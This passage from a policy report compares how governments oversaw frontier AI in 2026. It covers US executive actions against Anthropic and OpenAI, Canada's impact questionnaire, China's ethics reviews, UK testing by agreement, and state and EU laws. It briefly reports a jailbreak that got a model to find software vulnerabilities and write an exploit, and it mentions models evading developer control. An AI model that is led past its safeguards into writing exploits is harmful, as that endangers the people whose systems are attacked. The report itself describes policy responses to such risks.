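Few agency buyers could test a model's hacking ability themselves, so agencies have a practical reason to rely on a central review. In March 2026 CAISI agreed to help the General Services Administration evaluate AI for USAi, a platform where agencies try out and adopt models. A losing bidder could challenge the scoring in a contract award, but Tillipman doubts that the challenge would extend to the classified benchmark used for that scoring.

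Tillipman wrote in June, before the framework existed, so no agency could have rewarded participation in it. The argument was a forecast based on earlier programmes.

### From the "woke AI" order to a contract clause

Trump had already used federal purchasing for a different purpose. In July 2025 he signed EO 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which required agencies to buy only language models that follow the principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. That December, OMB explained how to apply the principles in memorandum M-26-04. The Energy Department then told its contracting officers to add an AI clause to the relevant contracts.

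The department's instructions make compliance "material" to whether a company can win a contract and be paid. As with the biology grants, that wording increases the risk of a False Claims Act case over a false certification. The department can also terminate the contract. According to Tillipman, the clause applies to subcontractors at every level.

A developer can therefore come under the clause without dealing with the government. Suppose a start-up licenses its language model to a software firm, whose scheduling tool is part of a larger system that the Energy Department buys. The main contractor has to pass the clause to the software firm, which passes it to the start-up. Like suppliers under Section 508, the start-up might then change the model for all its customers.

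The process took less than a year from the president's signature to a working clause. The principles concern political bias and do not require developers to test for dangerous capabilities. A president could use the same process to require such tests, although a court might ask how closely they related to the government's purchases.

### The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

The Pentagon began using Anthropic's Claude models in military operations in 2024, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic relaxed its usual terms for national security customers but kept its bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. His instruction went only to officials, but developers that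 wanted contracts would have to accept the language.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to agree. Anthropic refused on 26 February, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which cites the court's opinion. Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Venable's *Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026) reports that Hegseth announced that no military contractor could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this ban would have stopped an aircraft manufacturer with military contracts from using Claude to write advertisements for its civilian planes.

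On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier from contracts and from other contractors' products. It was the first such designation of an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). Three days later the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

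Hegseth had used two statutes, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts the law can reach | Defence Department | Potentially all federal agencies |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, DC |
| Early ruling | 26 March: blocked the designation for the time being | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
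| Main ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation upheld, 2–1 |

In the August ruling, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. Lin wrote that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that Lin also noted that the Pentagon kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation, which was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but found that it had gone much further.

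In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defended the Pentagon on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. Thayer argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty commanders face when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of its technology. A commander who relies on a model during an operation does need to know that it will work.

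The appeals court accepted a version of this argument a month later. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design to prevent it from performing national-security functions". Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and barring it from defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported. The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

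The majority's reasoning could affect safety practice beyond this dispute. Developers routinely change models after selling them, for example to repair a safeguard that someone has learned to bypass. If the ability to make such changes counts as a supply chain risk, a developer that wants defence work has a reason to give up some of its control. It could instead agree to seek the Pentagon's approval for each update, as NSPM-11 envisages for material changes, but urgent repairs might then take longer. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, argues that the ruling widens what counts as a risk and creates more uncertainty for contractors.

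Anthropic kept its two bans when Hegseth's deadline expired, but the pressure helped a competitor. OpenAI signed its own contract for work on classified systems a day after the government acted against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. When several companies sell similar models, the government can get the terms it wants by changing suppliers.

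### The export controls of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after Trump signed EO 14409. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity.

Officials then learned that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, Fable 5 had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code to exploit one of them. On 12 June Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026).

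The restriction also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, because export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign national as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Commerce can place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Under its own regulations, Commerce can also inform an individual company that it needs a licence because a product might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce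 often sends such "is-informed" letters to companies that sell chips to Chinese customers. Commerce does not publish these letters.

Commerce had never used these powers this way. Earlier controls on AI had applied to model weights, which a buyer could copy and take away. Fable 5's users only sent questions to Anthropic's computers and received answers. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had advised that using cloud software remotely was not an export if the customer received no underlying technology or source code. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests its sponsors thought the department lacked it. Mayer Brown saw a factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, but no precedent for a rule that covered foreigners from every country.

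Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Lutnick withdrew the controls within three weeks, so a court may never decide the question.

Anthropic and the government disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the vulnerabilities as minor and already known. The company later reported that every model it tested, including its much smaller Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026). Most of the technical detail comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in playing down the problem, but officials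 offered little public evidence against its account.

Lutnick lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June he exempted trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the restriction on Mythos 5. He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. He added that Commerce could reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments.

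The episode changed Anthropic's safety practice. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new automated filter, or classifier, that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised officials wider early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and the chance to test the safeguards as well as the models. It also offered staff and computing power for government testing, and began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

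It is harder to judge whether the public became safer. Anthropic reported that CAISI had tested both the old and new safeguards and considered both "extraordinarily strong". If they were that strong, the flaw was a weak reason to shut down a product worldwide. The commitments on future models may matter more than the repair. Early access is voluntary under EO 14409, but Anthropic's promise to cooperate on future models came with a threat of renewed controls.

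### GPT-5.6's limited preview

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone, but the government requested a limited release. That release began on 26 June, the day of the partial exemption for Mythos 5, and OpenAI gave officials the names of its first partners.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company did not think the process was quite optimal. According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, so the government's request had held up general release for at least 12 days.

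Anthropic received a legal order, while OpenAI received a request. No public evidence shows that officials threatened OpenAI with export controls, but they may not have needed to, because Fable 5 was still offline when OpenAI agreed to the request.

### The case for calling it licensing

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration has built the equivalent of a licensing system for frontier models without a statute. In his view, no single step created it, but officials now set the standard a model must meet, influence who gets it early, and decide when the public can use it. The action against Anthropic is an implicit threat to any developer that resists.

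Conner worries mainly about abuse. Without public rules, officials could secretly give one political party early access to a powerful model and deny it to the other, or delay one company's release to help a competitor. He does not allege that either has happened.

Critics with quite different politics reached similar conclusions. R Street, a free-market think tank, said the Fable directive imposed the compulsory preclearance that Trump had disclaimed ten days earlier, with even less process than the voluntary framework. The libertarian Cato Institute warned that developers would have to keep worrying about the next "creative" use of an old law. Even before the export controls, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz had said the order was effectively a licensing system, because he thought no sensible developer would refuse the president. He still preferred it to no federal policy, but wanted Congress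 to replace it with a proper law.

### The replies

Defenders of EO 14409 can correctly say that the order itself did not create a licensing system. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026) noted the day after Trump signed it that the order requires no licence or safety test and gives the government no power to stop a launch. But Lutnick acted under export law, and his letter did require a licence.

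The companies also welcomed the order. OpenAI said within days that it would give the government early access, and Altman wrote that the order "gets the balance right". Anthropic called it an important step. This support is weak evidence that they felt free to refuse. Tillipman gives other reasons for their support: they could help write the framework's terms, use a voluntary system as an argument against a compulsory one, and protect their chances of winning federal contracts. Anthropic has gone further and said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

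The need to protect national security is a better defence. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons on the day the controls ended. If a model could help an enemy break into a power grid, officials could hardly be expected to wait for Congress to write a new law. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But this defence supports government control of some releases without showing that the control is voluntary.

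The history of the Fable dispute complicates both sides' arguments. According to HSF Kramer (2026), Anthropic had given the government a preview of the model and worked with it to reduce the risks before release, but was placed under export controls anyway. So Lutnick was not punishing a refusal to cooperate. But cooperation did not give Anthropic a secure right to release its model, as an ordinary licence would have done until it was revoked. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein describes the position better. He argues that the government has enormous power over frontier models but no coherent legal framework for deciding when to use it, according to a summary in Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026).

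### Evidence that would settle the question

In June 2026 the government controlled when the public could use two leading developers' models. Officials did not finish the framework until August, so both cases may have been improvised responses to an unusually capable generation of models. Little is public about what has happened since, so it is unclear whether these controls became a lasting system.

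The clearest test would come if a developer released a covered model without offering early access. If the developer then kept its contracts and received no letter from Commerce, the framework would look voluntary. If officials restricted the model without identifying a specific danger, Conner's case would be much stronger. Outsiders would have trouble recognising either outcome without a public list of covered models.

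Congress could ask Commerce how many "is informed" letters it has sent to AI developers since June and why, how often officials requested a delay, and how long each delay lasted. If most reviews ended within 30 days and developers could release their models without waiting for approval, the process would be closer to consultation. The framework's text should show whether developers have to wait for an answer.

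Agencies publish many of their invitations to bid, so researchers can check without the government's help whether any agency requires participation in the framework or gives bidders points for it. Tillipman's forecast would be wrong if few agencies had done either after several years.

A court ruling on whether remote access to a model over the internet is an export would matter even more. If a judge decided it is not, Commerce would lose much of its leverage over models that developers run on their own computers, unless Congress passed the Remote Access Security Act. If Commerce won, it could send the next developer a similar letter with much less legal risk.

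## Executive directives in other countries

Trump's officials could pressure Anthropic and OpenAI because both companies are American and sell to the government. Few other governments have that kind of leverage over a frontier developer. Canada, China, the United Kingdom and the European Union have all issued AI rules or advice without passing a new law. Canada's directive is for government departments, China's measures cover companies as well as laboratories, the UK's principles are for regulators, and the EU's guidelines are for researchers and their funders.

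### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's Treasury Board is a committee of cabinet ministers that oversees federal spending and administration. Its directives are mandatory for federal organisations, much like OMB memoranda. According to the Government of Canada's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*, the Directive on Automated Decision-Making has been in effect since April 2019. It predates Trump's first order on agencies' use of AI by 20 months.

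The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive covers any system that makes or supports an administrative decision, meaning one that could affect a person's legal rights, privileges or interests. "Supports" is a broader test than OMB's "principal basis", so a model that ranks benefit applications would probably be covered in Canada even if an official then reviewed each file independently.

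Officials have to complete a questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes live, and then publish the final results. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, it works as follows:

1. Officials answer 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Questions about data carry the most points (55), followed by those about the system's impact on people (52).
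2. They answer 41 questions about consultation and safeguards, worth up to 77 points.
3. If the safeguards earn at least 80% of their maximum, officials deduct 15% from the risk score. Otherwise the risk score stands.
4. They divide the result by 169 to get a percentage, which determines the impact level.

The duties increase with the level. The table is based on the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The Board has since revised the directive, so some details may have changed.

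| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Expert review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice to the public | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published description of the system | Same as Level III |
| Final decision | System may decide alone | System may decide alone | A human must decide | A human must decide |
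| Approval | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

One published assessment covers a machine-learning system that helps sort employment insurance work so that officers can concentrate on active claims. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gives the system 30 points for risk and 29 for safeguards. This put it at Level I, so the department did not need an expert review or have to tell claimants about the system. Officials used an older version of the questionnaire, but the current maximums would give the same level. The safeguards would earn 38% of the available points, too few for the deduction, and the risk score would be 30 out of 169, or about 18%. The system would have needed about 44 risk points to reach Level II.

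The deduction matters more for a riskier system. Suppose a model that decides who receives a housing benefit scores 90 points for risk, or 53%, which is Level III. If the department earns 62 of the 77 points for safeguards, its risk score falls to 76.5, or 45%. That puts the system at Level II, where the model can refuse an applicant without a human making the final decision. A department can therefore use other safeguards to avoid requiring a human decision, which might matter more to the applicant.

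Officials who don't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. On risk questions, this makes a system look safer. The problem could be serious with frontier models, because their developers disclose little about training data and data questions make up almost a third of the risk score.

The Treasury Board Secretariat oversees compliance, and the Board can respond to violations with any measure that Canada's Financial Administration Act allows. The directive places duties on developers only if they supply the Canadian government. Under the 2023 text, a department that licenses proprietary software must obtain every released version of it and keep the right to test it or have outsiders audit it. Read literally, this requirement might include a model's weights, which a frontier developer would be very reluctant to hand over. The questionnaire's risk areas cover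 harm to the people affected by a decision, but not the chance that someone could use the underlying model to build a weapon.

### China's ethics committees

China's science ministry and other departments issued ethics review measures in autumn 2023, to take effect that December. The measures apply to universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies, whether or not the government pays for the work. According to the translation in AGORA's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023), an organisation must set up an ethics committee if it works in a field such as AI, medicine or the life sciences and its research touches "sensitive" ethical areas. The departments did not define "sensitive".

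A committee has at least seven members, including technical specialists, people with a background in ethics or law, and some from outside the organisation. It reviews projects that involve human participants, personal data or laboratory animals, and other projects that might threaten health, the environment or public order. For work on algorithms, it must consider whether the system is fair, transparent, reliable and controllable.

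Seven kinds of project need a second review by experts whom the government appoints:

- synthesizing new species that could have a major effect on people or the environment
- putting human stem cells into animal embryos and growing them in an animal's womb
- basic research that alters the genes of human eggs, sperm or embryos
- clinical studies of brain implants for neurological and mental illness
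- systems that merge humans and computers and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- algorithms, applications and systems that can mobilise or steer public opinion
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve safety or health risks

In April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other departments added measures specifically for AI. The new list for second reviews has three entries, which closely match the last three above. The measures also let "service centres" review projects for organisations without a suitable committee, which should help small companies. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) describes the measures as requiring a committee at every organisation that develops AI, but its translation supports a narrower reading, because the relevant article refers back to the 2023 rule about sensitive research.

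Suppose a private company in Hangzhou wants to develop an autonomous system that adjusts patients' medication. Before starting, the project's leader gives the company's committee a technical plan, the sources of the data, a risk assessment and an emergency plan. The committee normally has 30 days to decide. If it approves, the company applies to the provincial authorities, who appoint at least five experts. They normally respond within another 30 days, and two thirds of them must agree. The committee then makes the final decision and must normally review the project at least every six months. It can suspend or end the work if the risks change.

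This review starts much earlier than American pre-release testing. In principle, it could also cover a powerful system that a company builds only for its own use. But neither list mentions cyberattacks or AI that helps people make weapons. A committee could consider those dangers in its first review, though the ministries did not tell it to run any particular test.

The most capable Chinese models may also avoid the second review. A chatbot used by millions can probably influence public opinion, so it would be on the list. But projects that already need registration or approval under China's rules for generative AI, recommendation algorithms or synthetic media may be exempt if ethics is part of that process. For a public chatbot, the internet regulator's checks could therefore replace the expert panel.

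The word "ethics" also covers political control. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated the 2025 draft as *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, and its summary describes the committees' task as confirming that a technology endangers neither human lives nor the social order led by the Communist Party. A model could therefore pass after thorough testing for forbidden opinions but inadequate testing for dangerous abilities.

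Little is known about enforcement. Organisations must register their committees and listed projects on a national platform and report on both each year. The 2023 measures provide penalties for violations such as forging an approval or starting a project without one. The 2026 measures rely on penalties in existing laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress. But no penalty under either set of measures appears to be on public record. The legal guide publisher Chambers, in describing how AI rules are enforced, focuses on the internet regulator's campaigns against problems on online platforms.

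In May 2026 China's industry ministry started a pilot programme in regions that host national AI pilot zones. Its tasks include helping organisations set up committees, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). The programme is also meant to produce more than five standards and a database of risk cases, according to *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* (2026) from SESEC, a European standards project in China. Officials were still helping organisations form committees more than two years after the first measures took effect, so many AI companies may not have had a working one.

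### Britain's principles and testing by agreement

In a March 2023 white paper, the British government chose to leave AI to existing regulators rather than write a general AI law. It gave them five principles: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. Each regulator was to apply them with the powers it already had. The data protection regulator could apply fairness to a hiring tool, for example, while the medicines regulator could apply safety to diagnostic software. Ministers later asked the main regulators to explain their approach by the end of April 2024, but did not legally require them to follow the principles.

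This works best when a system has a specific use, but a frontier model has thousands, and no regulator was responsible for deciding whether such a model was safe to release. In November 2023, ministers created a separate body for that work, now called the AI Security Institute. They didn't need a statute because the institute is part of the government and has no powers over anyone outside it.

The UK government published a framework for civil servants' use of generative AI in January 2024 and replaced it with a broader *AI Playbook* in February 2025. The playbook has ten principles, including "meaningful human control at the right stages", but no scoring system like Canada's. Central departments must also publish records of certain algorithmic tools, a requirement that ministers imposed as policy rather than law.

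The AI Security Institute tests unreleased models only if developers agree. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities this way and that testers in other countries, including the United States, use its evaluation software. Developers have reason to cooperate because the institute's specialists may find a flaw before attackers do. The institute doesn't need permission to test a model whose weights anyone can download. It compared two such models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models and reports that they performed about as well on cyber tasks as frontier models released four to seven months earlier.

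The weakness of testing by agreement became clear in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from the UK's AI Security Institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The White House wanted to ensure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) notes that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

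The White House dropped the request in October, after 17 days, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). A frontier developer can launch a model in that time, and the British government had no legal means of ending the interruption. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to depend less on early access, for example by setting certification requirements for private testing firms. That would give Britain more testers, but the firms would also need developers' permission to access a model before release.

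### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement called the Manchester Compact. Britain will lead the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to agree on four "guardrails", set out in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
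2. Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
4. AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Burnham also created a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and asked companies to be transparent and work with the institute on new standards. The compact's effect will depend on these standards. Developers could not currently show that they meet the first guardrail for much more powerful systems. The institute told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on such systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

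A G20 compact could matter more than any British rule because the leading developers are in the United States and China, which are both members. But it would not bind a company unless that company's own government acted on it, and in the United States, mandatory checks would probably require a new statute.

Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the British government intends to seek this agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament. In December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, said that no one country could pass such a law and that it might cut Britain off from the newest models (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*, 2026). A developer could indeed decide that the British market isn't worth the trouble of a compulsory test. But the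 institute lost access in September without any such law, so avoiding legislation doesn't protect access.

In October the government tabled a clause in its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), an article in the opinion magazine UnHerd. The Prime Minister's Office did not mention this power when it summarised the bill in November. If Parliament passes the clause in that form, the institute's voluntary tests could gain legal backing.

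### The European Union's advice to researchers

The European Commission, the EU's executive, first published its non-binding *Living Guidelines on the Responsible Use of Generative AI in Research* in March 2024. It wrote them with EU member states and research organisations, and calls them "living" because it plans to keep updating them.

Researchers should disclose substantial use of generative AI, check its output and take responsibility for the result. They should avoid putting unpublished or sensitive work into a tool that might keep it, and should not rely substantially on generative AI for tasks that affect other researchers, such as peer review. The Commission advises universities to monitor how their staff use these tools and, where possible, to run tools they control. It asks funders to be open about their own use of AI and to design programmes that let applicants declare theirs.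 NIH addresses the same problems with binding rules.

Suppose a biologist in Lyon uses a chatbot to analyse unpublished data. Under the guidelines, the biologist should find out where the data will go and report how the chatbot contributed to the findings, but the chatbot's developer has no duties. If the biologist were training a new model to design proteins, the guidelines would offer little help with the model's dangers, because they cover how to use generative AI well in research rather than how to test new models.

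The Commission could limit itself to advice because the EU was adopting a binding law, the AI Act, at the same time. It can also make some expectations compulsory through grants, as American agencies do. Although the guidelines are voluntary, universities and other applicants for funding from Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, must declare in an ethics assessment whether their project involves AI.

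### Who is bound and who checks

| | Who is bound | Who checks | Effect on frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | Federal departments | The department, outside experts from Level II, and the Treasury Board Secretariat | Only as suppliers |
| China's ethics measures | Companies, universities, institutes and hospitals | The organisation's own committee or a service centre, then a government panel for listed projects | Direct, though public chatbots may skip the second review |
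| UK principles and AI Security Institute | No developer | Existing regulators; the institute, if the developer agrees | Voluntary tests before release |
| EU research guidelines | Nobody | Researchers, universities and funders | None |

Only China's ministries have used one of these instruments to subject a developer's research to compulsory review. An American lawyer would call the measures regulations rather than directives, because they bind private companies under statutory powers. The distinction matters less in China, where the ministries, the legislature and the courts all answer to the Communist Party. Chinese courts cannot annul a ministry's rules the way the US Supreme Court annulled Truman's seizure of the steel mills. Companies can still lobby officials while the rules are in draft.

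English judges ruled in 1610 that the king could not create new offences by proclamation, and a British prime minister still needs a statute to make a developer hand over a model. But British and Canadian ministers usually lead the largest party in the legislature, so they can often get the statute. A developer that refuses a British minister's request has to consider that Parliament might make compliance compulsory within a year or two. A US president whose party controls Congress can also threaten legislation, but party discipline is weaker there and most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate.

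Canada's ministers introduced a bill in 2022 to regulate private companies' high-impact AI, but it lapsed in January 2025 when the prime minister suspended Parliament. The Treasury Board's directive stayed in force, so departments buying AI models still had to follow detailed rules, but no comparable law covered the companies that build them.

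## Statutes compared with executive directives

Legislators in California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that bind the companies that build frontier models. Canada's AI bill lapsed, and the US Congress has not passed such a law. Trump has tried to curb the state laws with an executive order, but an order has much less force against a state than against a federal agency.

### California's SB 53

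In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on frontier models that was stricter than its successor, SB 53, and asked a working group to design a new framework, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) predicted that SB 53 would probably be the broadest transparency law for AI developers in the country.

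California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold from Biden's 2023 order. All of these developers must publish a basic report with each new model. They must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If lives are in imminent danger, they must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

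Most of the other duties fall on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. They must:

- publish a framework describing how they set danger thresholds, apply safeguards, use outside assessors and secure unreleased model weights
- follow that framework, review it every year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days
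- summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model
- send the state a confidential summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The term covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control.

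California sets no minimum standard for the safeguards in a framework. One developer could promise an outside test before every release, while another promises only to consider one. Because the attorney general can sue a large developer for breaking its own framework, a precise promise carries more legal risk than a vague one. A developer under commercial pressure can also weaken its promise and explain the change afterwards. Publication discourages this somewhat, because journalists and rivals can compare the old and new versions.

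The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in that much in about ten minutes. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller developer that hid an incident would break the law but not face this fine.

Whistleblower protection may do more to expose violations. Employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents may report a specific and substantial danger to the public, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager, and the developer may not punish them for it. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

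### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating amendments. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes the reason for the amendments, which was that the original "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The amendments, which Hochul signed in March 2026, copy most of SB 53.

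The main differences concern timing and administration. Under the amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, a developer must report an incident within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe that one occurred, so it can't delay the report by prolonging an internal investigation. A large developer also has to describe its practices "in detail", a phrase missing from the equivalent part of California's law. The law firm Davis Polk points out that the Act has no whistleblower protections.

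Large developers must file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and must pay a share of the cost of supervising them. The statement covers the company's identity, owners and contacts rather than the safety of its models, so the system is closer to registration than to licensing. It is run by a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the office opened registration in November and that the attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit a week later. Illinois also has a law that starts in 2027 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026).

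### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act covers companies anywhere in the world that put general-purpose models on the EU market. Since August 2025 they have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on, as Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* summarises.

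The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example needed 3.6 × 10^25 operations, so it would be over the European threshold but under California's and New York's.

The European Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year. Its AI Office and outside evaluators had trouble accessing some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos, The Next Web reported. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to investigate, order corrections and impose fines, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Officials can demand records, examine models and question staff, and the Commission has opened confidential channels for employees and users to report violations, according to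 JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026).

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties since 2 August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| Strictest duties apply to | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Same | Models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
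| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general and Department of Financial Services | European Commission |

For the company with $50 billion in revenue, the European maximum would be $1.5 billion.

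### Whether the laws cover an escape during testing

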